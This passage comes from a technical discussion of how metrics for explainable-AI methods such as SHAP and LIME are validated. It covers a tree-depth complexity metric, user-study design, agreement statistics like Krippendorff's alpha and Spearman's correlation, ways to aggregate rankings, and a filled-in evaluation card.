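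1. Assign people at random to see SHAP explanations, LIME explanations or none. Everyone studies the same 20 cases along with the network's output for each.
2. Ask everyone to predict the network's output for 20 new cases, without any explanations. If the SHAP scores were visible, people could add up the bars and read off the answer, because the scores sum to the output minus the average.
3. Balance the new cases so that guessing is right half the time, and include plenty that the network gets wrong. Otherwise people could do well by knowing the subject, as the Cardiff students could by learning about wine.

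The outcome is the share of predictions that match the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. Time is worth recording as a second measure because it changes most reliably with size. The result shouldn't depend on ratings of trust or satisfaction.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Suppose people are right about 70% of the time, and their true ability varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The researcher then needs about 32 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between SHAP and LIME. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 130 per group, or 390 across three groups.

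If the depth metric ranks SHAP above LIME, the SHAP group should predict the network's outputs significantly better than the LIME group. It should also do better than the group without explanations; otherwise, the metric has at best ranked two explanations that didn't help.

A positive result would support the ranking for this network and this task, but it would be weak evidence for the metric in general, because depth would pick the better of two methods half the time even if it were unrelated to understanding. Agreement on five separate tasks would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only once in 32 attempts. A smaller experiment could rank four methods on one task. A metric unrelated to understanding would match the exact human order once in 24 attempts, and with a control group the experiment would need about 650 people, fewer than Slack and colleagues analysed.

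## Comparing a tree-based ranking with the rankings of other metrics

Tests with hundreds of people are expensive, so researchers more often defend a metric by showing that other metrics favour the same explanation method. Ahmed and Alpkoçak do this when they note that other researchers also prefer SHAP to LIME. How much such agreement is worth depends on three questions, each with its own statistic:

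| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Does the metric give the same order again on other data? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Does it give the same order as other metrics of the same property? | Spearman's rank correlation |
| Does it respond to the property at all? | The rank of explanations whose quality is known in advance |

Psychologists call a test reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it should. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied both ideas to metrics for image explanations. They point out that a metric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability is not enough. Ranking explanation methods alphabetically, for example, is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure how good the explanations are.

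### How consistently a metric repeats its ranking

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far a group of raters agree:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) treats each image as a rater and ranks the explanation methods by their scores on that image. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random.

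Suppose a metric ranks SHAP above LIME on eight of ten datasets. Of the 45 pairs of datasets, 16 disagree, so $D_o$ is 0.356. The ten rankings contain ten first places and ten second places, and two drawn at random differ with probability 10/19, so $D_e$ is 0.526. Alpha is therefore 0.32. It would be 0.62 if SHAP ranked first on nine datasets, and −0.06 if each method ranked first on five. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) interprets values below zero as systematic disagreement, but here the lowest possible value is −0.06, which means only that the datasets are evenly split.

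An average ranking can be correct even when alpha is low. If SHAP wins on 600 of 1,000 images, alpha is only 0.04, although so large a majority would almost never occur by chance. SHAP is better on average, but knowing this hardly helps to predict the ranking on the next image.

The researcher has to choose different raters for a score-trained tree, because depth describes the whole tree rather than one explanation. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their tests for a similar reason. Separate datasets or networks can serve as raters. Bootstrap samples of one dataset can too, but they only show whether the ranking would hold for another sample of the same abstracts. Ahmed and Alpkoçak used one network and one collection of texts, so their study doesn't show whether the ranking is reliable across networks or text collections.

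Tomsett and colleagues saw no need to repeat their measurements on the same data because their explanation methods and model were deterministic. LIME is not deterministic, so a ranking that includes it needs repeated runs on the same data.

### How often unrelated metrics agree

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of the same $m$ methods. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, then

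$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

With two methods, $\rho$ can only be 1 or −1, and two unrelated metrics give the same ranking half the time. The next table gives the chance of identical rankings with more methods. The two-sided probability also counts complete reversals.

| Methods | Possible orders | Chance of the same order | Two-sided probability | Lowest correlation significant at 5% |
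|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | None |
| 3 | 6 | 17% | 0.33 | None |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 0.083 | None |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.89 |

With five methods, a rank correlation of 0.9 isn't significant in a two-sided test. Four of the 120 possible orders differ from the original by one swap of neighbours, and each has a correlation of 0.9. Adding the perfect match and the reversals of these five orders gives 10 orders, or a probability of 0.083. A researcher who predicted agreement in advance can fairly use a one-sided test, which halves the probability. Then 0.9 is significant with five methods, and a perfect match is significant with four. A comparison of two methods on one dataset can't reach significance in any test.

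Some studies compute Spearman's correlation differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* leaves out the random baseline, correlates two metrics' scores across images for each explanation method separately, and then averages the results. This uses many more data points, but it shows whether the metrics give high scores to the same images, not whether they rank the same method highest. Two metrics could both score every method higher on easy images while one always ranks SHAP first and the other LIME.

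### What the papers that favour SHAP measured

Ahmed and Alpkoçak describe six earlier comparisons that included SHAP and LIME, by research teams led by Messalas, Ramon, Lin, Antwarg, El-Shawi and Jesus. By their account, the results were:

| Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messalas | Running time, theoretical guarantees and four other traits | SHAP better on three, equal on three |
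| Ramon | Features to remove before the class changes, share of cases explained, time | A third method first, then SHAP, then LIME |
| Lin | Effect and coverage of the important features, on images, text and sound | Of six results, a third method won three, LIME two and SHAP one |
| Antwarg | Whether the scores locate noise in unusual cases | SHAP better |
| El-Shawi | Six metrics, including time, similarity and separability | SHAP best on three for tabular data; LIME best on two for text |
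| Jesus | Ratings by fraud experts | SHAP higher |

Four of the six comparisons favour SHAP over LIME outright. If each were a coin flip, at least four would favour SHAP about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak support. It is weaker still because none of the comparisons used tree depth. Ramon's count of features to remove is the closest to a measure of complexity, while running time does not measure an explanation's complexity. The fraud experts' ratings are the kind of human judgment that the tree was supposed to replace.

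The two comparisons that report separate results for text are the most relevant, since Ahmed and Alpkoçak also worked with text. In Lin's comparison, LIME had the best score for effect and a third method had the best coverage. In El-Shawi's comparison, LIME came first on similarity and separability. Neither result proves that LIME explains text better, but the published results on text don't consistently favor SHAP.

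### Tests of metrics from 2019 to 2024

Tomsett and colleagues trained an image classifier to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked four explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, and an edge detector that ignored the classifier. Their metrics replaced pixels and measured how the classifier's output changed. Each metric had two versions, one using the dataset's average colour as the replacement and the other using random colours.

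Tomsett and colleagues found that such details could change the measured faithfulness significantly, and that the metrics weren't measuring the same quality. The metrics could also be statistically unreliable on individual images. They conclude that rankings based on these metrics can be untrustworthy. Their evidence supports this well for single explanations, but less well for averages over thousands of images, for the reason given above.

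A metric's reliability depends partly on the model being explained. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also uses alpha and proposes changes to classifier training to raise it. An alpha measured on one network may therefore not hold for another.

Later work paid more attention to validity. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call the rating of metrics "meta-evaluation" and offer a tool, MetaQuantus, for identifying reliable ones. Even without a correct explanation to compare against, a researcher can check that a metric's score stays the same after a harmless change and drops after a harmful one. Tree depth passes the harmless-change check for the scale of the explanation scores but fails it for the column layout.

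*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummies, such as random scores. The dummies serve as controls because a sound metric should rank them last. A metric that ordered all twelve at random would put the three dummies in the last three places only once in 220 attempts, so the test is hard to pass by chance. With just SHAP, LIME and one dummy, a random ordering would put the dummy last a third of the time.

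Stassin and colleagues report that the dummy explainers exposed limitations in the metrics, and that some metrics were so highly correlated that they may be redundant. Tree depth has a problem with such controls, because a dummy that writes the true class into one column can get a shallower tree than any real method. A more graded control would damage SHAP's scores in four increasing steps, then check whether the depths of the five trees, one from the original scores and four from the damaged versions, fall in the expected order. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120.

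LATEC, a benchmark presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), made these comparisons on a much larger scale. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, and mainly produces rankings. The benchmark's designers varied the settings of the five top methods and found their performance robust. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC as evidence that conflicting metrics produce unreliable rankings. Both claims can be true, because a ranking can stay the same when the settings change and still depend on the choice of metric. Elangovan and Ting also cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, in which the ranking of eight methods varied markedly with the network, the dataset and the evaluation procedure.

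### Newer comparisons

To compare tree depth with other metrics of the same property, a researcher first has to identify those metrics. Names alone are a poor guide, as the example of "consistency" shows. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups of similar function. They also list seven qualities that metrics assess, such as fidelity, continuity and parsimony. If tree depth measures any of the seven, it would be parsimony.

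Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, use that word for the distance between one method's scores and those of the other methods. Their "stability" compares the explanations of similar cases. Lower is better for both. They explained random forests trained on four public datasets:

| Dataset | Consistency, KernelSHAP | Consistency, LIME | Stability, KernelSHAP | Stability, LIME |
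|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.45 | 1.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Adult income | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Heart disease | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Cervical cancer | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

On the German credit data, SHAP is more consistent and LIME more stable, but on the income data the reverse is true. Over the four datasets, alpha is −0.17 for consistency and about 0.13 for stability. Four datasets are too few to estimate alpha precisely, but they show that a result from one dataset may not hold on another. On the cervical cancer data, the consistency ranking also depends on the version of SHAP, since TreeSHAP's consistency of 0.36 would put SHAP ahead of LIME.

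The consistency figures also favour SHAP because three of the six methods in the study are versions of it. Each version is compared with five methods, two of which are also versions of SHAP, and this can make it look more consistent than it otherwise would. If the three versions gave identical scores and the average covered all five distances, removing the two duplicates would raise SHAP's average distance on the German data from 0.45 to 0.75.

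On artificial data, Ayad and colleagues found that SHAP's explanations were the furthest from the correct importance scores, despite SHAP's agreement with other methods. Part of this gap comes from how they defined "correct", and a known-answer test depends on that definition just as a tree-based test depends on its reference tree. In one task, the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is true, and they assign each feature half the importance. But the features have different averages, so if a feature counts as true when it is above zero, the first is true half the time and the second 84% of the time. Knowing only the first moves the expected label from 0.50 to 0.16 or 0.84, while knowing only the second doesn't change it. If the features are independent, exact Shapley values would give the first about 73% of the credit on average.

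*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of agreement between metrics. It tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics, on eight datasets and four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. For each metric, it ranked the methods on every combination of model and dataset, then averaged the ranks. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant.

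Five faithfulness metrics, all of which alter parts of the input and measure the effect on the output, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth, Sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, Monotonicity and Infidelity, correlated with no other faithfulness metric because, according to Saifullah and colleagues, neither produced a meaningful ranking. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and a little noise made it 0 most of the time. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to almost every method. The researchers therefore judged both metrics unsuitable for this setting.

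The other five metrics agree with one another, but this may be partly because they share a procedure. They replaced parts of a document with the same neutral values that the explanation methods used. Two of the methods that did best on faithfulness, occlusion and feature ablation, score a feature by replacing it and recording the change in output. The metrics do almost the same thing, which gives these methods an advantage. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the scores would be similar under a different kind of change.

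The complexity results are directly relevant to tree depth. LIME was among the four best methods and KernelSHAP was clearly the worst, the reverse of what Ahmed and Alpkoçak concluded. The settings may explain the difference, since both methods had only 200 samples per explanation and LIME usually includes a penalty that keeps its explanations short. However, these metrics measure the explanation itself, not a tree grown from many explanations.

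Complexity metrics don't always agree. Three that use only the attribution scores had correlations of around 0.54 to 0.66 with one another. A fourth, which also queries the model, had little or no correlation with them. Tree depth depends on both the scores and the class labels, so it's not obvious which complexity metrics it should match.

### When disagreement is useful

Metrics that measure different properties may rank explanation methods differently, because an explanation can be short or stable and still be wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues note that even faithfulness and plausibility to people need not correlate. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that researchers should report each property separately, because disagreement between metrics shows how far a result extends.

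Their example is a network that classifies brain tumours in MRI scans. They trained one version normally and another to give consistent explanations when an image is flipped or cropped. The second version's explanations overlapped more with the tumours that radiologists had outlined. The share of scans in which the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Faithfulness showed no such pattern:

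| Faithfulness metric | Better if | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Iterative removal of regions | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Akter and colleagues are right that better overlap with the tumour doesn't establish better faithfulness. But in the table, metrics of the same property also disagree, which their argument about different properties doesn't explain. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the standard deviations across the five test groups, so there may be no real difference. The study used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed.

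Insertion and deletion can also disagree because they measure different qualities. Insertion adds features to a blank input in order of importance, so it rewards features that are sufficient for the output. Deletion removes them from the complete input in the same order, so it rewards features that are necessary. In the "$x_1$ or $x_2$" model, each feature is sufficient for the output at the input (1,1) but neither is necessary, so a researcher should decide which quality matters before treating the disagreement as a fault.

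### When several rankings can become one

Metrics use different scales, so averaging their raw values would let the largest numbers dominate. Using ranks avoids this. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) follows LATEC in ranking the methods separately for each metric, then reports the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks within each property. It treats methods that rank high on both faithfulness and plausibility as preferable for clinical use. This is a sensible way to aggregate because it keeps the properties separate, shows where metrics for the same property disagree, and bases the final preference on the intended use.

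But ranks don't show the size of a difference. When only SHAP and LIME are compared, they rank first and second whether they differ by three levels in depth or by 37 points in accuracy.

Mean ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose method A beats method B on three of five metrics, for a mean rank of 1.4 against 1.6. Now add method C, which comes last on those three metrics and falls between B and A on the other two. A's mean rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B is now ahead. Near-duplicate metrics also distort mean ranks. An average that included all five of the strongly correlated faithfulness metrics in the document study would count one procedure five times.

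Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, go further in combining properties. They rate LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchor on complexity, faithfulness and stability. They use these ratings to weight each method, then merge the three explanations into a single ranking of features. They concede that a satisfactory result is hard to define, and mainly aim to keep the merged explanation from being the worst on any metric.

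Their complexity metric shows how a weak component can slip into such a system. If $R_i$ is the rank of feature $i$ and $d$ is the number of features, the metric is

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{R_i}\Big)\log(d+1)\,\big(1+0.5\,\mathrm{std}(R)\big)$$

Unless features tie, every explanation contains the same ranks, from 1 to $d$. Their sum and standard deviation are therefore the same for all explanations, so the metric can't distinguish a simple explanation from a complicated one.

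Combining different properties also requires weights. Suppose that on a common scale from 0 to 1, SHAP scores 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.4 for simplicity, and LIME scores 0.6 and 0.7. SHAP ranks higher only if faithfulness has more than 60% of the weight. A single rank is defensible if each metric has passed known-answer controls, near-duplicate metrics count once, and the researcher chose the weights for a stated purpose before seeing the results. The report should then include the separate ranks and the weight at which the top-ranked method changes. If one method is best on every property, the scores don't need to be combined.

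### A report form for a tree-based ranking

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose that any study introducing a metric include a one-page form describing what the metric measures, where it applies, how well researchers have tested it and how it relates to other metrics. They identify recurring gaps from eleven surveys of the field, such as metrics with no stated target property and conflicts that nobody discusses. They also cite a survey that found several papers using the same name for different metrics.

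The most valuable field is "gaming risk", where an author explains how a method could score well without getting better. But Gipiškis and Kurasova deliberately don't require any particular test, so an author can complete the card by admitting that there is no validation. They provide a filled-in example but don't test whether the cards improve reporting.

The table below fills in their card for a score-trained tree. The last four rows are additions for anyone who uses the metric to rank methods, because their card describes a metric rather than the result of a particular comparison.

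| Field | Entry for the score-trained tree |
|---|---|
| Metric name | Average weighted class depth |
| Target property | Complexity of the explanation method, according to Ahmed and Alpkoçak; strictly, the average number of splits that a tree uses to separate the classes by their scores |
| Grounding level | Functionally-grounded, with no human participants |
| Evaluation context | Scores for individual predictions; so far one network, one set of medical abstracts, SHAP and LIME |
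| Assumptions | The scores contain no leaked labels, the columns mean the same thing for both methods, and fewer splits mean a simpler explanation |
| Implementation | Holistic AI's Python library computes the same quantity under the name weighted average depth |
| Validation evidence | No repeated runs, known-answer controls or tests with users |
| Gaming risk | An explainer can write the class number into one column and get a shallow, accurate tree |
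| Known failure cases | Depth changes with the column layout, the splitting rule, the sample size and random noise in the scores |
| Relationship to other metrics | Unknown for the same explanations; complexity metrics in the 2026 document study favour LIME over KernelSHAP |
| Disagreement handling | For claims about users, give priority to a test of whether people can predict the model's output |
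| Limitations | Unsuitable as evidence of faithfulness or ease of understanding |
| Settings (added) | Class explained, meaning of each column, samples per explanation, splitting and pruning rules, division of the data |
| Result (added) | Difference in depth at equal accuracy, with a 95% interval |
| Ranking reliability (added) | Alpha across datasets or networks, and how many of each |
| Controls (added) | Depth and accuracy for shuffled scores, a code for the predicted class and a code for the true class |
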